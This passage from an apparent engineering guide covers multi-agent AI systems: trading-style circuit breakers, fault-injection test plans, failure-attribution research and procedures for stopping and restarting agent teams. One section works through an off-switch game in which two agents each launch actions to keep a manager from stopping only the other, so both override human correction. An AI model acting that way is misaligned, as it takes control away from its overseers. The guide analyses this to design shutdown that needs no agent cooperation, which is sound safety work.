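A pause helps only if something can change while it lasts. During the Flash Crash, a five-second pause gave buyers enough time to place new orders. The bookselling programs had many hours between reactions, but nobody used that time to change the rules, so a longer wait would only have delayed the price rise. When a program pauses a conflict between agents, it should block further changes, let the agents read and explain their goals, and call someone who can change their instructions.

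The person asked to settle a conflict between agents needs authority over all the agents involved. A developer who is responsible for only one of three conflicting instructions can't settle the dispute alone. The request should show the instructions side by side, list the changes already made and ask for one decision, such as which language to use. Until the person answers, the last working version should stay in place. This is slower than letting the agents compete, but it leaves the decision with the people who gave the instructions.

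### When the agents have different owners

If one company runs all the agents, it can read their instructions, compare them and stop every agent at once. When agents belong to different owners, there may be nobody who can do any of this. Each owner sees only one side of the exchange, and a person called in to help can't give orders to the other side's agent.

Financial regulators have long faced this problem with automated traders. After the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, they put limits on the markets where the programs trade, as well as relying on each firm to restrain its own programs. During the crash, some exchanges had halted or slowed trading in certain shares while others kept trading them, sometimes at much lower prices, according to an SEC bulletin for investors. The fall wasn't broad enough to trigger the existing market-wide halt. New rules required the exchange that listed a share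 to pause trading if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. CME Group also urged regulators to make price limits uniform across the markets for shares and related contracts.

FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility*, a guide from the organisation that oversees US brokers, describes the system now in use:

1. For each share, the system calculates the average price over the past five minutes and sets a band above and below it.
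2. No trade may take place outside the band.
3. If the price reaches the edge of the band and generally doesn't move away within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

These trading rules can be applied without knowing how the programs work or which one started the price movement. A shared service for AI agents could use the same approach. For example, an online marketplace could hold back unusual price changes, and a site that hosts code could freeze a file when agents from different companies keep reversing each other's edits. However, applying the rules to agents in general is an extrapolation, because they were written for trading.

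A band that follows recent prices can also miss a steady rise. If a marketplace had allowed increases of up to 30% a day, the fly book would never have triggered a pause, because its price rose by 27% a day and the band would have risen with it. The marketplace would also need a fixed limit, such as requiring a person to confirm any price over ten times the original.

Cancelling transactions gives some protection when a limit takes effect too late. Exchanges and FINRA later cancelled trades made on 6 May 2010 at prices 60% or more away from those just before the fall. A marketplace can do the same only if it delays delivery or payment long enough to notice a problem. Participants should know the cancellation rule beforehand.

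Some agents interact without a shared service that could impose limits, for instance when one company's purchasing agent negotiates by e-mail with another's sales agent. Each owner must then set fixed limits on prices, spending and the number of replies. Between two agents, one owner's limits are enough to stop a runaway reaction, because the gain of the whole loop falls to zero when either agent stops reacting. In a market with thousands of agents, the others can continue the reaction after one stops.

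## Testing a system and tracing a failure to its cause

Limits on replies, prices and spending help only if they take effect in time. A team can check this before launch by causing failures on purpose and watching how the whole system responds.

### Why testing each agent alone is not enough

Testing each agent alone can't reveal faults caused by how the agents' actions combine, such as the renamed function in the web shop. Running the agents together a few times isn't enough either, because the result may depend on the order of their actions. Two agents that take ten steps each can interleave them in 184,756 ways, and perhaps only a few of those orders cause a failure.

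Testers also need to know what counts as correct. *FLARE* (2026) points out that agent systems usually lack a specification, and that descriptions of each agent's job are scattered across prompts, code comments and configuration files. Testers can start by writing down a few rules that must hold in every run, such as "no customer receives the same refund twice" or "no task stays claimed for more than a day".

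### Planting faults on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately introducing a fault into a running system. A program placed between the agents can delay a reply, deliver an old version of a file, change a figure in a report, reject requests as a full queue would, or stop an agent mid-task. This lets testers produce a rare situation as often as they like.

Agents tend to cope better with a tool that fails than with one that returns bad data. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five single-agent setups by changing one tool's reply. The setups passed about nine in ten tests in which the tool failed, but only about half of those in which it returned bad data.

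In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted 15 types of fault in three multi-agent systems. They changed agents' instructions, rewrote their outputs, or repeated and redirected their messages. Designs that sent work back for correction neutralised over 40% of the faults that made one-way pipelines collapse. More advanced models weren't always more robust, because they followed corrupted instructions more strictly.

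In a much larger study, *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted 15,882 faults in teams of agents working on 100 tasks, including online shopping and software repair. In each team, a worker gathered evidence and passed it on for a final decision. The researchers dropped, delayed, shortened or corrupted one message, or replaced it with an old one, and 80.2% of the runs failed.

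| Arrangement | Route of the evidence | Success despite a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Worker to verifier to decision-maker | 3.3% |
| Hierarchical | Worker to supervisor | 3.2% |
| Flat | As in sequential, plus a direct copy from worker to decision-maker | 53.0% |

These figures probably overstate how fragile ordinary teams are. Five of the six kinds of planted fault affected the hand-off of finished evidence, and two of the arrangements had only one route for it. The researchers also counted some runs with the right answer as failures because the required evidence was missing.

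The flat team's advantage came from its second copy. When the fault occurred before the worker had produced the evidence, the flat team did less than one percentage point better than the others. Switching to the flat arrangement fixed 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching to another model fixed at most 4.5%. Hierarchies did best in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, where a judge could compare two debaters' answers, but the hierarchy here had only one worker, so the supervisor had nothing to compare.

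Agents could also recover if they had a later chance to look again. In one set of 110 runs on a shop's administration pages, the researchers withheld a page the worker had requested. The worker later received a table from the site in 82 runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs in which it received no later table all failed.

The system always detected when evidence was missing or late. But 76.2% of the failures caused by shortened messages produced no immediate sign of trouble, because the messages still looked valid. Checking only the final result can also miss errors. In a smaller test, every flat team succeeded, yet in 97.2% of the runs an agent accepted faulty evidence at some step.

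Zhou and colleagues then tested two remedies on 106 failures. Resending lost messages and discarding duplicates fixed 67.9% of them, and checking the evidence and fetching it again fixed the rest. Neither remedy could replace the other. In a further test, the two remedies failed even when combined if the same fault affected every route to the evidence. Getting another copy of a corrupted report doesn't help, so the agent must go back to the source.

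### A small test plan

The number of runs a test needs depends on how rare a failure has to be. If n runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about

3.84 / (n + 3.84)

at the usual 95% level of confidence.

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 16% |
| 35 | 10% |
| 73 | 5% |
| 381 | 1% |

Twenty runs are enough to expose a safeguard that fails half the time, but too few to confirm that one almost never fails. Comparing two designs also takes many runs, about 200 of each to reliably distinguish an 80% success rate from a 90% one.

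Each planted fault needs an expected response, or nobody can say whether the system passed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests, for example, that an orchestrator should retry after a timeout and then ask for help, and should reassign the task of an agent that crashes. A plan for the web shop could look like this:

| Fault | How to plant it | Sound response | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
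| Delayed reply | Hold back a report until after the timeout | The orchestrator asks again and uses only one copy | 35 |
| Outdated file | Change a file just after an agent reads it | The harness blocks the write, or the agent rereads the file | 73 |
| Wrong claim | Change one price in a report | A check rejects it before anyone uses it | 73 |
| Full queue | Reject all requests for two minutes | Agents slow down, and the load returns to normal afterwards | 20 |
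| Missing agent | Stop a worker halfway through a task | Its locks expire and another agent takes over safely | 35 |

The wrong claim and the outdated file get the most runs because they can do damage without raising an alarm. The plan has 236 runs with faults. Another 64 runs without faults would show how often the team fails anyway. At $2 per run, all 300 would cost $600. The runs should use a copy of the system so that a planted price never reaches a customer.

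Testers should also confirm that each planned fault was actually injected. In Zhou and colleagues' main experiment, 318 of the 16,200 planned faults were not, and counting those runs would have made the teams look more robust than they were. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that marks every injected fault in the trace.

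How long a fault lasts also matters. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) distinguishes permanent, temporary and intermittent faults, and bases its mix of the three on 57,240 discussions of software problems and proposed changes. Retrying can overcome a temporary fault but only adds load if the fault is permanent, so the full-queue test should include some runs in which the queue never clears.

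### What to watch in operation

After launch, a few measurements can reveal trouble early. A rise in any of them has more than one possible cause, so it is a reason to examine the trace.

| What rises | Possible failure | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wait for a resource | Deadlock or abandoned lock | Whether the holder is itself waiting, or has crashed |
| Retries per accepted request | Overload | Whether retries fall when new work stops |
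| Tokens per finished task | Rework, stalled planning or unreadable output | What the most expensive tasks repeated |
| Overwritten or reversed edits | Lost updates, or agents undoing each other's work | Whether the later agent had read the earlier edit |
| Identical messages or tool calls | Livelock or an endless conversation | Whether the shared state is still changing |

The token count should include failed attempts. *LumiMAS* (2025) describes how output in an invalid format raised token use and running time because the agent couldn't process it.

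Delays between agents are hard to recognise. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, planted ten types of fault in five applications. When they delayed a tool by 15 seconds, its calls typically took 15 seconds longer. When they delayed a request between agents by the same amount, the request took anywhere from 3 seconds less to 26 seconds more, because the receiving agent's working time varied. An alarm for slow hand-offs therefore needs a record of how long similar tasks normally take.

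Language models were poor at diagnosing these faults from a trace. The best one named the right type in 24.8% of cases, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten types. No model found the faulty component more than 31% of the time, or got both right more than 22% of the time. Adding a fault-free trace of the same task helped with some types. It raised detection of oversized inputs by up to 55 percentage points, but it didn't help models notice that a safety check had let a forbidden request through.

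A person or program also needs to compare a random sample of finished work with its sources, because none of the measurements in the table would reveal a shortened message that an agent accepts without question.

### What MAST shows about common failures

MAST is the best-known attempt to count failures in agent teams. Cemri, Stoica and colleagues collected 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. Six experts first read about 150 of the traces, each spending more than 20 hours, and grouped the failures into 14 modes.

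| Group | Failure modes, as shares of all failures found |
|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating steps 15.7%, not recognising when to stop 12.4%, disobeying the task 11.8%, losing the conversation history 2.8%, disobeying a role 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acting against one's own reasoning 13.2%, straying from the task 7.4%, not asking for clarification 6.8%, restarting the conversation 2.2%, ignoring another agent 1.9%, withholding information 0.85% |
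| Checking the work (24%) | Checking wrongly 9.1%, checking too little or not at all 8.2%, stopping too early 6.2% |

The second group's name is somewhat misleading. Its largest failure mode, acting against one's own reasoning, can occur in an agent working alone. Withholding information and ignoring another agent, which clearly involve two agents, account for less than 3% of all failures. The group's total also differs from the 36.9% that Yang and colleagues used in their argument about concurrency.

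Three experts labelled traces separately, five at a time, and discussed their disagreements after each round. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This shows that trained people can apply the definitions consistently, though the evidence comes from few traces.

An automated judge, OpenAI's o1 model, then labelled the full collection for about $1.80 per trace. It agreed with the experts on 94% of labels, with a kappa of 0.77. The 94% figure is inflated because most failure modes are absent from any given trace, so "absent" is usually the right label. The judge missed 23% of the failures that the experts had marked, and the experts had not marked about 17% of the failures it reported.

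Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix two of the systems. One was ChatDev, a simulated software company in which agents play roles such as chief executive and programmer.

| Success rate | Original | Better instructions | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 programming tasks | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, short coding problems | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, mathematics | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
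| AG2 with GPT-4o, mathematics | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

In ChatDev, the better instructions let only senior agents end a discussion, and the new arrangement repeated the work until the chief technology officer agent accepted it. The number of tasks solved, out of 32, rose from 8 to 11 with the better instructions and to 13 with the new arrangement. With so few tasks, chance could explain much of the gain. In AG2, a new division of roles helped with GPT-4o but made no clear difference with GPT-4. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) argues that failures between agents are the hardest to fix because better prompts don't solve them.

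Most of the traces in MAST come from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its percentages may not hold for current systems. MAST also counts the errors in a run without establishing whether they caused it to fail. In ChatDev, faulty checking appeared in 25% of failed examples and 20% of successful ones. Failing to recognise when to stop appeared in 10% of failed examples and no successful ones, so it is a more likely cause of failure.

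Shah and colleagues (2026) looked at causes more directly in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*. They collected 13,602 resolved problem reports and accepted code changes from 40 software projects and analysed 385 faults in detail. They found that failures rarely stay within one component. Their data covers faults that developers noticed and fixed, so it probably misses many silent ones.

### Naming the responsible agent and step

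Failure attribution means finding the agent and step that made a run fail, usually the earliest error that led to the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains the two common scores. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a method picks the right step. Agent accuracy is the share in which it picks the right agent, even if the step is wrong, which is easier when each agent acts many times.

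Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced the Who&When dataset in 2025 to test how well language models can identify the agent and step that caused a failure. Human experts labelled its 184 failed runs, all by GPT-4o agents. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 come from automatically designed teams and 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-built system. The original study had language models read the whole trace at once, judge it step by step, or repeatedly halve the section to search. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

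*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) presents EMFA, a method that follows how an error passes from one step to later ones. The paper reported that EMFA had the highest step accuracy of the methods it compared on both parts of Who&When. But step accuracy was well below agent accuracy for every method, and EMFA was worse at naming the agent in some of the longer traces. A developer can use such a method to decide where to start reading a trace, but its output alone isn't enough reason to change an agent.

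A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failed runs in which the decisive error is known, so it doesn't rely on people's opinions about the cause. *ReCast* (2026) describes how its makers planted one error in each of a set of successful runs and kept only those that then failed. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, however. *BLADE* (2026) tests attribution on both kinds and withholds the correct answer to the task, which someone investigating a real failure often doesn't have either.

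According to *DeFA* (2026), some runs have several acceptable answers even when the errors were planted. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several defensible explanations. Models did better when the researchers asked them several times and accepted a range of answers. Part of the low step accuracy may therefore come from tests that allow only one answer.

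### When no single step is to blame

Suppose two servers keep a shop online, and at least one must stay on. Agent A sees that B's server is running and switches its own off for maintenance. Agent B does the same at almost the same moment, and the shop goes offline. Each decision would have been right a minute earlier or later. If we blamed the earliest error, we would blame whichever agent happened to act first, and in a rerun that might be the other one. The harm in the canary case also depended on timing, because one agent read an image before the other repaired it.

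Correcting one step at a time can fail to find the cause of a failure when agents make the same mistake. If two research agents both give a writer the same wrong price, correcting one report may not change the result. In that case, the method would identify neither report as a cause.

Replaying a failed run with one change gives better evidence of the cause than reading the trace. Suppose the factory order fails in 17 of 20 unchanged replays, but in only 2 of 20 when the purchasing agent receives the correct forecast. The incorrect forecast was then very probably a cause. The unchanged replays show how often the failure disappears without the correction, which here is 3 times in 20.

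For the two servers, it helps to replay the run with the agents working one at a time, as suggested earlier for overlapping work. If the failure disappears, the remedy is a rule for taking turns or a check at the moment of switching off, and retraining either agent would be pointless. For the two wrong prices, the investigator has to correct both reports together.

Replays can also narrow down where a long run went wrong. If a run has 64 steps, the investigator restarts it, say, ten times from the state after step 32. If most of these restarts succeed, the decisive error came later, and if most fail, it came earlier. Halving the range six times in this way leaves one step and takes 60 partial runs. The method works only if agents rarely recover from the error.

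To replay a run, the harness must save the messages, the agents' contexts, the shared files and the replies from tools. It must run the replay in a copy of the environment so that, for example, no e-mail is sent twice. If a changed agent makes a tool call that wasn't in the original run, there will be no recorded reply to it, so the copy needs working tools of its own.

### Stopping every agent

Stopping agents one by one can fail, because an orchestrator may replace a stopped worker or give its task to another. It is safer for one program to stop them all, in this order:

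1. Stop handing out tasks and starting new agents.
2. Let actions already under way finish if they take only seconds, then withdraw the agents' access to shared state and outside services.
3. Stop the agents, along with any background programs and scheduled jobs they have started.
4. Save the traces, contexts, locks and list of unfinished actions.

This program should work without the agents' cooperation. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) show in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that agents which each accept correction may not do so as a group. In their model, an agent can act without permission, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. The person knows what the action is worth but sometimes chooses wrongly. If the agent's estimate of that worth has an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, and β measures how error-prone the person is, the agent prefers to wait when

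|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

With σ and β both equal to 1, the agent waits if it expects a value between −0.5 and 0.5. An agent that is surer of itself, or trusts the person less, is more likely to act alone.

Suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager can stop both. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and their joint value is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. Each agent expects 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other. Either agent would wait if the other were switched off, since 0.48 is below 0.5. The table shows what agents 1 and 2 expect, in that order, when both are active:

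| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10 and 0.10 | 0.41 and 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18 and 0.39 | 0.39 and 0.40 |

Agent 1 expects a better result from launching than from waiting, whatever agent 2 does. If agent 1 launches, agent 2 also expects more from launching (0.10) than from waiting (0.03). Each launches to prevent the manager from running only the other's campaign. Both therefore override the manager, although each would expect a better result if both waited.

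The problem disappears if the values of the agents' actions add up, because one agent's choice then doesn't affect what the other gains by waiting. A small departure from this can bring the problem back. An agent that expects 0.4 from its action, below the limit of 0.5, would wait when alone. If acting together adds a bonus of 0.15, its action is worth 0.55 when the other agent acts, which is above the limit.

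In the example, two agents each choose once, simultaneously and without communicating, and calculate their best move exactly. It doesn't show how often language-model agents would resist being stopped. The agents in the example can also override the manager, but a program that withdraws their access would remove that power.

### Undoing partial work and restarting

Once the agents have stopped, the team has to decide what to keep. Suppose an agent wrongly changed a price from 100 to 80, and another agent then used 80 in a newsletter. Restoring the price leaves the newsletter wrong, and if it has already gone out, the team has to send a correction. The traces show which agents read the value after the change, so someone can check everything that depended on it. The team should undo changes from the latest to the earliest, and restore an old value only if nobody has already corrected the wrong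 one.

Restarted agents should get fresh contexts, because their old ones describe a state that no longer exists. The program that assigns tasks should cancel old locks, remove duplicate requests from the queue, and record which external actions have already succeeded. If the status of a payment is unclear, the program should check it with the payment service before retrying.

Restarting all the agents at once can recreate an overload. Suppose 200 agents use the service described earlier, which can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. Each agent sends 60 extra requests when it restarts, to reload its files. If all 200 restart together, they send 12,000 of these requests, which would take the service two minutes to answer even if it received no others. Retries could then keep the service overloaded.

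If one agent starts every four seconds instead, reloading adds only 15 requests a second, and the total never exceeds 95. The whole team is running after about 13 minutes. The first few agents should repeat the task that failed, with the fix in place, before the others start. If waiting times or retries begin to rise, the program should start no more agents until they fall.
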